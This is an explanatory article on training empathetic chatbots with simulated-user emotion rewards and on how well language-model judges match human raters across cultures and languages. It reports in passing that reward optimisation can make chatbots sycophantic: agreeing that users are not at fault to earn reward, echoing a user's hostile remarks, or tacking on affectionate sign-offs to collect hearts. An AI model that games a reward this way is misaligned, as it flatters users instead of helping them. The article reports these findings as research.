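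In an invented example, Mei is a 26-year-old nurse whose supervisor took credit for her new shift plan. Her goal is to talk it over with a friend, and her hidden intention is to be praised for something specific she did. Her score starts at 40. She writes that she doesn't know why she bothers, and the chatbot suggests complaining to hospital management. Mei did not want advice, so the score falls to 34. She answers that she isn't looking for a fight. The chatbot says this must be hard for her, and the score rises to 36. She mentions that the plan took her three evenings. The chatbot replies that she gave up those evenings so that her colleagues could sleep, and that few people would have done it. The score rises to 45. If the conversation ended there, the reward would be 0.45.

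The same replies could have earned a different reward with another profile. A user who wanted advice might have welcomed the first reply, and one who finds direct praise embarrassing might have disliked the last. Culture could also affect the reward, but only if the model that writes the profile or plays the user takes it into account.

### What the training achieved

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 500 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3 simulating the user. They compared GRPO with PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. The best version was trained with PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply. On 100 new scenarios, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76 to 9 percent. Scores for mathematics and following instructions dropped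 by less than two points.

The small model improved less in ordinary chat than in emotional support, the kind of conversation it was trained on. In ordinary chat, which the researchers also tested with simulated users, its score rose from 37.8 to 62.1, and 30 percent of conversations still ended below 10. A 2025 version of GPT-4o scored about the same as the trained model on emotional support (79.9) but much higher in ordinary chat (80.9).

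It also did worse with a more reserved user, who revealed less and was harder to please. Its emotional support score fell from 79.2 to 59.6, although DeepSeek-V3 played this user too. A model trained with the reserved user scored even lower, with 44.7 for that user and 66.4 for the standard one. The researchers suspect that a strict user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from. If so, developers can't make a chatbot suit reserved people simply by adding reserved users to the training.

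### What "verifiable" means

RLVER stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards. In mathematics, a reward is verifiable because software can compare an answer with the correct one. Comforting someone has no single correct answer, but Wang and colleagues call their scores verifiable because the simulator derives them from the user's profile and the conversation by a fixed procedure and writes out its reasons. This lets a reader check whether a score follows from the profile, but not whether a real person would have felt better.

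Other researchers describe the task differently. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable". *Echo-N1* (2025), which presents a companion chatbot trained with its own reward models, calls such conversation "intrinsically subjective".

DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so the rise to 79.2 shows that the chatbot learned to raise DeepSeek-V3's scores in new scenarios. It doesn't show whether people would agree with those scores. Zhang and colleagues report that SAGE's mood scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on an established questionnaire about counselling relationships, and at 0.79 with ratings of empathy in the dialogue. But DeepSeek-V3 also produced these ratings, so the correlations mainly show that its ratings are consistent with its mood scores.

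In their one comparison with people, four annotators read 100 dialogue contexts and said whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, the annotators agreed with the simulator 85.3 percent of the time and with one another 78.5 percent of the time. This is good agreement, but they had the same information as the simulator, including the profile's rules about which replies would please the character. They could apply those rules without knowing whether real people react that way. The comparison also covered only the direction of the mood change, while the reward depends on its size too.

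Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, provide better evidence. Three annotators rated conversations from 100 new scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which system had produced them. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.3 before RLVER-style training and 3.0 after it. The training produced replies that the annotators preferred, although they were judging how the chatbot treated a simulated user rather than themselves.

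### Personas without a country

SAGE's persona template has fields for name, age, gender, occupation, habits, hobbies and way of speaking, but none for country, culture or first language. The worked example is Li Jiajun, a 28-year-old singing teacher. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reuses SAGE's personas and includes a conversation about Wang Ziming. At least some of the characters seem to be Chinese, but two names are little evidence about the several hundred others. Zhang and colleagues list multicultural scenarios among their plans.

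Adding a nationality to each profile might not be enough, given how little it helped to assign models a nationality in the earlier tests.

### What later systems changed

RLVER gives a whole conversation one reward, so in Mei's case the unwelcome advice would receive the same credit as the praise that followed. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the user's mood and the relationship separately, and uses the changes after each turn to give more helpful replies more credit. It also adds scenes in which the chatbot must make up for a mistake or hold a boundary under pressure. In the boundary scenes, all 15 models tested left the simulated user worse off on average.

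They also limited how much GRPO magnifies tiny differences in reward, by dividing by at least 0.1 even when the standard deviation was smaller. In the earlier example, where two styles score 0.70 and 0.69, this would shrink the advantages from ±1 to ±0.05. Without the limit, their trained 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 14.4 instead of 22.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. This suggests that magnifying small differences is also a problem with emotion rewards, although the experiment did not examine style or dialect.

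Bo and colleagues reward the chatbot for two things, the user's emotional relief and the user's progress in thinking about the problem, and shift weight from relief to progress as the user calms down. In one conversation, relief starts with a weight of 0.8 and progress with 0.2, and the weight on progress later reaches 0.758. A reply that improved relief by 5 points and progress by 2 would score 4.4 at the start (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) but only 2.7 later. If one improves while the other gets worse, both get a weight of 0.5.

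Wei and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user but varied how readily the user opened up, how upset they were and how much they trusted the chatbot. The chatbot trained most on the kinds of user it succeeded with about half the time. This raised the average human rating from 3.0 to 3.5. In one example, the RLVER-style model agreed with a woman's hostile remarks about her partner, and her score fell from 40 to 10. The new model recognised that she wanted respect for her work as an artist, and her score rose to 98.

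Other systems don't use a simulated user's score. *ESCRAG-R1* (2026) trains a reward model on preferences between counselling replies. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* discusses rewards based on written criteria and argues that their priorities should change during a conversation.

### The argument for a cultural risk

The concern about culture rests on three premises:

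- The reward reflects one model's assumptions about what comforts people.
- People differ in what comforts them, partly because of culture.
- Training moves the chatbot towards the model's assumptions.

If all of them are true, the chatbot should improve most for people whose preferences match those assumptions. It could improve less for others, or even get worse.

There is good evidence that simulators differ in what they reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average score of the chatbots they tested rose from 46.5 to 64.8. GPT-4o rewarded simple reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave low scores to comfort without an analysis of the problem's cause. A uniform increase in scores would cancel out in training, but a preference for reassurance would still affect what the chatbot learns.

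Zhu and colleagues found that simulators also favoured the chatbot built on the same model. Qwen3-Max ranked third of 15 chatbots when it also played the user, but eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself as the user and tenth with Qwen3-Max. In a comparison based on more than 4,000 human judgments, the two came eighth and ninth. Without these self-ratings, the two simulators ranked the chatbots very similarly (a rank correlation of 0.93), though they could still share a cultural bias.

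The evidence that culture affects what comforts people is more indirect, because the research on valued feelings concerns what people want to feel, not which replies help them when they are upset.

Several results support the claim that training moves a chatbot towards its simulator's assumptions. Zhu and colleagues trained two chatbots with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user. The larger one gained 25.3 points when Qwen3-Max also played the user in the test, but only 13.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. With the same change of simulator, the smaller one kept 40.3 points of its 44.8-point gain. Its scores fell most in scenes about giving comfort and building rapport, possibly because simulators' ratings differ more on warmth than on whether a chatbot admitted a mistake. In Bo and colleagues' tests, an RLVER-trained model scored 12.8 points higher on mood than its starting model with one simulator,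 but only 3.0 points higher with another.

Bo and colleagues also varied the simulated users in the first stage of training. Each user has a curve that determines how upset the user can be and still welcome help with thinking. Training with a different curve for each user raised the average score by 14.6 points, compared with 1.6 points when all users shared one curve. A chatbot that practises only with users who react alike may therefore learn little about comforting anyone else. None of these curves represents a culture, and the researchers warn that simulators may not reflect needs across cultures.

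The conclusion remains untested in this work. Neither Wang and colleagues nor the teams behind the later simulators report asking people from different countries to judge a chatbot before and after training. A test would need to compare how much the chatbot improved for each group. The starting model in RLVER did so badly that people in many countries might prefer the trained version, so unequal improvement seems more likely than outright harm.

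### Hearts from real users

Developers can avoid a simulator's assumptions by training chatbots on feedback from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, but only about 0.1 percent of replies get one. The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart, and raised the share with hearts in the training data to 10 percent so that the model had enough of them to learn from.

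They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety and tested the resulting chatbots on live users. With a weight of 0.1 on the heart reward, users gave hearts 9.7 percent more often. With a weight of 0.3, they gave hearts 28 percent more often, which would be a rise from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies if the usual rate applied. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the team optimized too heavily for hearts, the chatbot began to end its replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

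The reward model also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a reply that refuses their request. Filtering such cases out of the training data hardly helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the problem. RLVER has a related weakness. In 66 of its 500 training scenarios, the user wants to hear that they are not at fault, so the chatbot can earn a higher reward by agreeing, whether or not the user is at fault.

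Hearts come from real people, but only from those who use them. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often give them to end a conversation warmly. People may also differ in how readily they give hearts. Suppose two groups of users like equally many replies, but one puts a heart on three of every 1,000 replies it likes and the other on only one. The first group would then give three quarters of the hearts, and nearly all the replies the second group liked would count as examples without a heart. The reward model's input includes the earlier conversation, so it could learn to tell the groups apart, but it would have only a third as many hearts to learn the second group's preferences from.

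## Language models as judges across cultures

RLVER's simulated user scores replies on behalf of one invented character. Developers also use language models more directly, as judges that rate a reply's empathy or its fit with a culture. This is much cheaper than recruiting readers in every country, but it works only if the judge's ratings resemble those readers' ratings. CARB measured whether models recognise a culture's customs. Other researchers have compared judges' ratings with ratings by people from the culture, and found agreement ranging from very high to none.

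### Comfort in English and Ukrainian

*SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) is the closest of these comparisons to emotion because it tested judges on replies to people in distress. GPT-4o produced 500 messages in English and Ukrainian about stress, panic, loneliness, internal displacement and tension. Most of the Ukrainian text came from machine translation. DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered every message in both languages. A jury of three other models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) then rated each reply from 1 to 5 for empathy, natural language and cultural grounding, meaning whether the reply took the user's language and background into account. A native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English rated 300 of the 3,000 replies.

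The jury's average ratings correlated with the native speaker's at only 0.20 for empathy and 0.15 for naturalness. For cultural grounding the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The jury also rated empathy 0.28 points higher than the native speaker did and naturalness 0.51 points higher. It rated cultural grounding only 0.11 points lower overall, but the table, which averages the published scores over the three chatbots, shows that the error was large in both languages.

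| Quality | English: native speaker of Ukrainian | English: jury | Ukrainian: native speaker | Ukrainian: jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 3.43 | 3.56 | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| Naturalness | 3.64 | 3.69 | 2.77 | 3.82 |
| Cultural grounding | 3.50 | 2.70 | 2.80 | 3.42 |

On cultural grounding, the jury's scores were 0.80 points too low in English and 0.62 too high in Ukrainian, so the errors nearly cancel when the two languages are averaged. The jury was also too lenient about empathy and naturalness, mostly in Ukrainian. It rated all three chatbots as better adapted to the user's culture in Ukrainian than in English, whereas the native speaker rated Gemini and Llama much worse in Ukrainian, by 1.2 and 1.1 points. Chorna suggests that the jury rewards grammar and structure, while the native speaker marked down clichés and phrases that sounded translated. The jury may also have treated the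 use of Ukrainian as a sign of cultural fit.

The correlation for cultural grounding probably understates how useful the jury is within one language. It pools English and Ukrainian replies, so the opposite shifts lower it even if the jury ranks the replies in each language fairly well. In Ukrainian, the jury put DeepSeek-V3 first on all three qualities, as the native speaker did.

All the human ratings come from one person, who may be stricter in Ukrainian than in English because faults are easier to hear in one's first language. One person's ratings are also noisy. If a second native speaker's ratings correlated with these at 0.5, even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. Noise of that size would not explain a correlation of 0.20, but adding a second rater could change the gap between the languages.

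*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that language models were generally reliable where experts agreed, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. Results in Japanese are mixed. On *EmplifAI* (2026), a Japanese dataset of empathetic medical dialogues, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, gave a GPT model's replies between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on every measure, while crowdworkers did not give them perfect scores. For most of the other chatbots, the judge's scores correlated moderately or strongly with people's.

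### Stories for five African communities

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, compared language-model judges with several raters from each of five communities. Seven language models wrote four-paragraph stories about everyday life with diabetes, with an image for each paragraph. The stories were in Portuguese for the Xichangana community in Mozambique and in English for the other four. Nineteen community members rated how well 199 stories fitted their own culture, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, used the same scale.

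In the table, rater agreement is an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the raters give each story the same score. The last two columns show the range over the five judges.

| Community | Raters | Rater agreement | Raters' average score | Correlation with judges | Judges' average minus raters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 0.63 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 0.81 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
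| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 0.60 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 0.33 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |
| amaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 0.63 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |

None of the amaXhosa correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With 40 stories per community, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to pass that test, so the judges may still have had a weak ability to rank these stories.

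Disagreement among the raters cannot explain the low correlations. The average of the two amaXhosa raters' scores had a reliability of 0.77, so a good judge could have reached a correlation of about √0.77, or 0.88. For Xichangana, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.81. The raters for Luo agreed with one another as well as the raters for amaXhosa did, yet the judges did far better on Luo. But two women in their late twenties supplied all the amaXhosa ratings, and other members of the community might have agreed with the judges more often.

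Adding GPT-5.5's difference from the raters to the raters' average gives it an average score between 60 and 63 in every community, while the raters' averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2. It therefore looks harsh on the Kikuyu stories and extremely lenient on the Xichangana ones, although it scored both about the same. Some of the variation in the raters' averages may come from how strictly each group used the scale, but the Xichangana raters did have specific complaints, such as Portuguese that sounded Brazilian and a patient who wore a hat in hospital, which they considered disrespectful.

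The two kinds of error affect different uses of a judge. If a judge scores every Xichangana story 40 points too high, the excess cancels out in training, but a developer could still conclude from the scores that the stories were good enough to publish. For amaXhosa stories, most judges' average scores were about right, but training on those scores would reward the wrong stories.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) found in *CuBEs* that language model judges agreed most with annotators in countries where the annotators agreed most with one another, such as Nigeria. They had 60 annotators in 12 countries decide whether an AI system in a short scene was showing a bad behaviour, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. Every country gave the same majority answer on only one of 11 questions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 had adapted the scenes to each country, and only five annotators in each country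 rated them, so some of the variation may come from the scenes or from chance.

### Mistakes that local readers notice

*JuICE* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada, asks judges to mark the exact words that are wrong, which shows what they overlook in a way that a single score doesn't. It uses 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice that language models wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models searched each text for cultural and linguistic errors, and native speakers then checked the results. The final collection has 7,470 errors.

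Some of these errors concern emotion. One Indonesian story describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A grader that relies on the usual associations of English words would probably score the sentence as cheerful. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character goes to a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. A judge could not refute either sentence by looking up a fact.

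The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the listed errors, and 46 percent of the passages it marked were on the list, for an F1 of 0.51. Older Gemini and GPT models had helped find the errors, which may give their successors an advantage. No judge caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. But the list includes only errors that every human checker accepted, so some of the judges' false alarms may be real mistakes.

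The six best judges caught 36 to 72 percent of plain mistakes in language and 25 to 55 percent of wrong connotations. They did worst when a text left out something local readers would consider essential, catching 19 to 31 percent of these omissions. Adding definitions and examples of each type of error to the prompt raised the share of errors found by the open model Gemma 4 from 34.0 to 38.5 percent, but lowered its precision from 60 to 52 percent.

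### Pictures that divide two groups of raters

*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines why a judge may agree with one culture more than another. Its benchmark, VOIR DIRE, uses images, so the results apply only indirectly to emotional text. It has 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings, half with American subjects and half with Chinese ones. Each comes with a question that asks for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food is a typical subject because Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while people in mainland China tend to associate it with fresh, reliable meals.

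Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every picture. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects agreement for chance, was 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese. But the two groups' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups recognised which culture a picture showed, so their disagreement was about its merits.

The six judges in this test, three from American and three from Chinese developers, were closer to the Chinese ratings (1.03 points away on average) than to the American ones (1.37). Many people would expect the opposite from judges trained largely on English text. The difference came entirely from the pictures of Chinese subjects, where the judges were 0.94 points from the Chinese ratings and 1.83 from the American ones. On pictures of American subjects, they were slightly closer to the American ratings (0.87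 against 1.10).

The developers' location mattered little. On Chinese subjects, the American models' ratings were also much closer to those of the Chinese raters, and the Chinese models showed this pattern only slightly more strongly.

### How avoiding low ratings creates a lean

Lee and colleagues attribute much of the lean to the judges' tendency to avoid low ratings. Depending on the judge, only 6 to 16 percent of ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 pictures that the Americans rated 2 or lower, the share was only 10 to 24 percent.

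Suppose that American raters give a convenience-store meal a 2 and Chinese raters give it a 4. A language model judge that has no information about either culture but seldom scores below 3 might give it a 3.5. That score is 1.5 points from the American rating and 0.5 from the Chinese one, so the judge would appear to match Chinese taste. Any score above 3, the midpoint between the two ratings, has this effect.

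If the judge's rating *j* is at least as high as both the American rating *u* and the Chinese rating *v*, its two errors are *j* − *u* and *j* − *v*. The difference between them is

(*j* − *u*) − (*j* − *v*) = *v* − *u*.

The judge's rating cancels out, so the size and direction of the apparent lean depend only on the difference in leniency between the two groups of raters.

Which culture the judges seem to favour depends on the selection of pictures. Lee and colleagues chose contested pictures to split the two groups, which differed by an average of 2.16 points over Chinese subjects and 1.38 over American ones. With pictures on which the Americans were usually more lenient, the same judges could seem to favour American norms. The result is not evidence that language models generally prefer Chinese norms.

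The lean may not come entirely from avoiding low ratings either. On average, each group rated pictures of its own culture higher than pictures of the other's. A judge that applied local standards, Chinese for Chinese food and American for American food, would also give mostly high ratings and show much the same lean. The 39 pictures that both groups rated 2 or lower could help separate these explanations, because a judge with local standards would rate them low and one that avoids low ratings would not.

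The researchers repeated the test with 60 real photographs. The two groups again disagreed, and the judges again leaned towards the Chinese raters on Chinese subjects, though less strongly (0.18 points instead of 0.44 on the matching generated pictures).

### Asking the judge to be someone else

One remedy is to tell the judge whose taste to apply. Lee and colleagues tried prompts such as "You are an American" and longer ones giving an age range and preferred social media. They placed each judge's ratings on a scale from −1 (matching the Chinese raters) to +1 (matching the American raters). For Chinese subjects, the average was −0.35 over all prompts and −0.20 with American personas. On a picture that Americans rate 2 and Chinese raters 4, this would change the judge's rating from 3.35 to 3.20. An American persona moved only one of the six judges, Llama 4 Scout, past the midpoint.

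Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges have a cultural orientation as well as a tendency to avoid low ratings, and that the orientation remains after this tendency is partly corrected. But the correction was far from complete. Even with the most effective American persona, the judges gave a 1 or a 2 to only 22 to 27 percent of the 213 pictures that Americans disliked. The missing low ratings could still account for much of the remaining cultural lean.

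Showing the judges example ratings worsened the lean from −0.35 to between −0.40 and −0.44. Before each question, the researchers showed the judge five other pictures with human ratings, one for each point on the scale. The judges gave no more low ratings than before, but their share of 5s on Chinese subjects rose by 4 to 7 percentage points. Using examples from American rather than Chinese raters changed the lean by at most 0.04. Five pictures may be too few to convey a group's taste, especially when every set contains one example of each rating.

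Giving models personas has also had mixed results with text. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the ratings chosen by people from each demographic group. Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best.

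Giving a persona to models trained to follow instructions made little difference on average, because opposite effects largely offset each other. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator moved its ratings further from those of real Black annotators, especially for offensiveness. Agreement on offensiveness fell by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to shifting about 30 percent of the probability by one rating in the wrong direction.

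The models seem to have exaggerated a real difference. Black annotators rated comments as more offensive than the average annotator did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a Black persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings of offensiveness hardly differed from the average (0.003), yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. In versions of the models without instruction training, personas improved the match with human ratings for every group, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training introduces the problem.

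The effect of personas on emotion labeling depends on the model. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested models on ISEAR, the collection of emotional events on which assigned nationalities had barely changed GPT-4o's accuracy. Adding the writer's age raised the accuracy of the small model Mistral 7B by 12.9 points, but every persona tested made Gemma and DeepSeek less accurate.

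Across five tasks, prompts with one to three personal details usually worked best, and complete profiles did worse. Part of this difference may be luck, because ISEAR has seven details about each writer, which allow 35 sets of three but only one complete profile. The best of 35 attempts will tend to look good by chance.

### What one agreement figure hides

Developers often justify using a judge by citing a single number for its agreement with people, but that number depends on which people they include. Suppose a developer pooled the American and Chinese raters, and the Americans rated a meal 2 while the Chinese rated it 4. The average would be 3, so a judge that answered 3 would have no measured error, even though it was one point away from each group. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend comparing judges with each group separately.

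A single agreement score can also hide weak agreement on particular questions. In a Singaporean test for *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026), people and a judge model chose the better of two replies written in the role of a particular kind of person. On overall quality, weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.57 between the judge and people, about the same as between two people (0.55). Agreement between the judge and people was 0.63 on whether a reply expressed the right values, but only 0.32 on whether its tone and reasoning sounded authentic. Of the qualities judged, tone matters most for emotion.

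The choice of statistic can matter just as much. In the sentence-level test of *JuICE*, Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85 percent of sentences correctly but found only 24 percent of those with errors. Its overall accuracy was still high because most sentences had no errors. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns of the same effect when one answer dominates. It also found especially weak agreement between judges on cultural sensitivity, so averaging the scores of several judges may hide their disagreement.

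A judge's agreement with people also depends on whether it compares replies or scores them one at a time. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a comparison that included Bengali, Marathi, Punjabi and Odia. Chance-corrected agreement with people averaged 0.49 when the judge compared two replies and 0.31 when it scored them one at a time, as the jury in *SPLIT* did. Comparing replies may therefore improve agreement across languages, although Kondapally and colleagues found that it can increase bias against a dialect.

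*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) shows that agreement statistics can differ widely for the same ratings. Gemini 2.0 Flash and a human annotator scored 1,238 answers on four criteria. On one criterion, their scores differed by at most one point for 98 percent of the answers and had a rank correlation of 0.88, but they were identical for only 22 percent, and weighted kappa was 0.26. The model ranked the answers in nearly the same order as the annotator, but its average score was twice as high (1.56 against 0.77). It might therefore satisfy a developer choosing the best of several drafts, but it would mislead one deciding whether the answers were good enough for Igbo readers.

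## Remedies: who labels, how results are reported, and what the law covers

Telling a grader to answer as a member of a particular group takes almost no effort, but such persona prompts had small or mixed effects in most tests. The other remedies take more work. Developers can hire annotators from the communities whose texts they score, preserve those annotators' disagreements, correct old labels, keep records about raters, and check a grader against several groups of readers before training on its scores. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from classifiers, and no one appears to have tested whether any of them changes the emotional tone of a trained chatbot.

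### Fluent annotators in 28 languages

For *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages, mostly from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, and had fluent speakers label the texts. Crowdsourcing sites have few workers who speak languages such as Igbo or Emakhuwa, so the team recruited labelers directly for most languages.

The annotators marked every emotion they thought the writer might have felt, choosing from anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, and rated each from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators rated it 1 or higher and the average over all annotators is above 0.5. If two of five annotators rate the anger in a text as 1 and the others rate it as 0, the average is 0.4 and the text gets no anger label. If one of the two rates it as 2 instead, the average rises to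 0.6 and the text gets the label, even though three of the five annotators saw no anger.

To check reliability, the researchers repeatedly split each text's ratings into two random halves and counted how often both halves put the text in the same class. Agreement was generally above 60 percent, which they consider high, but this measure does not correct for agreement by chance. Kappa, which does, varies widely between the languages. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.63 for the Kinyarwanda emotion labels and only 0.20 for the Swahili ones.

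The table shows the highest average F1, as a percentage, among five models in each of three conditions. The prompted models were large language models given eight labelled examples, and the trained models were much smaller.

| Language | Prompted | Trained on the same language | Trained only on other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80 | 86 | 70 |
| Latin American Spanish | 73 | 77 | 57 |
| English | 66 | 71 | 38 |
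| German | 59 | 64 | 47 |
| Hausa | 52 | 60 | 38 |
| Igbo | 37 | 48 | 18 |
| Kinyarwanda | 34 | 51 | 30 |
| Swahili | 33 | 28 | 22 |
| Yoruba | 27 | 33 | 12 |
| Emakhuwa | 20 | 21 | 13 |

In Igbo, a small model trained on 2,880 labelled texts beat every prompted model by at least 10 points, and labels from other languages were a poor substitute. This is good evidence that local labels are worth paying for. But models trained on local labels did worse than the best prompted model in Swahili, where the annotators often disagreed, and much worse in Afrikaans (37 against 61). Developers have since replaced the prompted models, and newer ones may need fewer local labels.

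Annotators wrote most of the Hindi sentences after researchers asked them for emotional sentences on a given topic, while the Yoruba texts came from the news. The gap between Hindi and Yoruba therefore does not show how much harder Yoruba is for a model.

A dataset for a language is also not a dataset for a culture. *BRIGHTER* has separate collections of Brazilian and Mozambican Portuguese, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 52 on the Brazilian collection and 40 on the Mozambican one. The Brazilian texts are social media posts and the Mozambican texts are news headlines, so the difference in scores may have little to do with how Brazilians and Mozambicans express emotion.

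Emakhuwa, which is also spoken in Mozambique, allows a better comparison. The team translated the Mozambican headlines into Emakhuwa and apparently reused the original labels, since both collections have identical reliability scores. Qwen scored 40 on the original headlines and 20 on the translations. The country, the content and probably the labels were the same, so the drop must come almost entirely from the model's poor command of Emakhuwa. A developer who saw only the two scores might mistake the drop for a cultural difference.

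The Latin American Spanish collection combines YouTube comments from a whole region and has 12 annotators, so it cannot show whether Mexican and Chilean readers differ. Many of the other collections had only three annotators in total, too few to represent a community, and Muhammad and colleagues don't claim that these annotators represent one. They forbid commercial use of the data without their approval, so a company that wants to train a grader may have to collect its own data.

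### Keeping the minority's labels

Hiring annotators from a community achieves little if a majority vote then discards their labels. Suppose ten people read the message "you a fool for that one", and seven label it anger and three label it joy. The vote records anger, and a classifier trained on many such messages learns to give them an anger score close to 1.

One alternative is to train on the share of votes, known as a soft label. If the classifier gives the message an anger score of *p*, its training error is

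−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = 0.7. The classifier therefore learns to return 0.7, and the minority's reading survives in the score. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5 the message still gets the anger label, so soft labels help only developers who use the score itself.

Small panels make the true split hard to see. If 70 percent of all readers would choose anger and 30 percent joy, and a dataset has three annotators per text, all three agree on 37 percent of such texts (0.7³ + 0.3³), which then look undisputed. On another 19 percent, two of the three choose joy, so the majority vote produces a label that most readers would not choose. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) argues that earlier work on disagreement neglected the error caused by having few annotations per text. It also treats disagreement as a ceiling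 on accuracy. On the message about the fool, no single label can match more than 70 percent of readers.

*Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that keeping annotators' disagreement does not necessarily raise F1 but can make a model's probabilities better reflect how divided people are. This is useful for a grader because a reward is usually a score rather than a yes-or-no label.

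Another approach is to predict how each annotator, or each group of annotators, would label a text. Belay and colleagues tested this on 40 datasets, 14 of them for emotion. They compared each pair of annotators on the texts both had labelled, and grouped those who agreed most. They then trained a model with a shared base and a separate output for each group, and combined the outputs by vote. This model averaged an F1 of 49.2 on the emotion datasets, compared with 45.1 for a model trained on majority labels.

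The gain is real but modest, and it does not measure fairness to a minority, because the researchers scored every method against the majority label. A model that correctly predicted the three joy votes would have received no credit for it. In nine of the 14 emotion datasets, the same three to five people had labelled every text, so each "group" was a single person. The method also cannot supply a reading that no annotator had. It raised the F1 on GoEmotions from 46 to 50, but all 82 of that dataset's annotators came from India, so no grouping of them will show how Americans read the comments.

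*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that directly scored predictions of disagreement between annotators. Teams had to predict either the distribution of labels for a text or the label that a particular annotator chose. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference, but not emotion. One team found that information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions most. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, instead gave a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels. The model predicted that annotator's new labels well, and combining its predictions for individual annotators gave competitive estimates of the whole panel's label distribution.

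Earlier labels were also more useful than demographic data in the Polish study of readers' feelings. Miłkowski and colleagues derived a measure from each reader's past ratings, and it explained 32 percent of the variance in that reader's new ratings even without the text. Ratings of a few texts seemed to be enough to estimate it. The measure may partly reflect how people use a scale, since some readers rate everything strongly. A chatbot company could ask users to rate a few replies and adjust its grader to each user, without assigning anyone to a culture. But users who didn't rate any replies would get the default grader.

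### Choosing whose reading counts

Even if the labels preserve disagreement between groups, someone must eventually decide how to combine their readings, because a policy is trained on one number per reply.

Suppose that a grader predicts anger separately for speakers of African American English and for other readers. A reply in the dialect gets 0.1 from the speakers' model and 0.8 from the other. A reply in standard English gets 0.3 from both. If the speakers' model has weight *w*, the dialect reply's combined score is

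0.1*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.7*w*.

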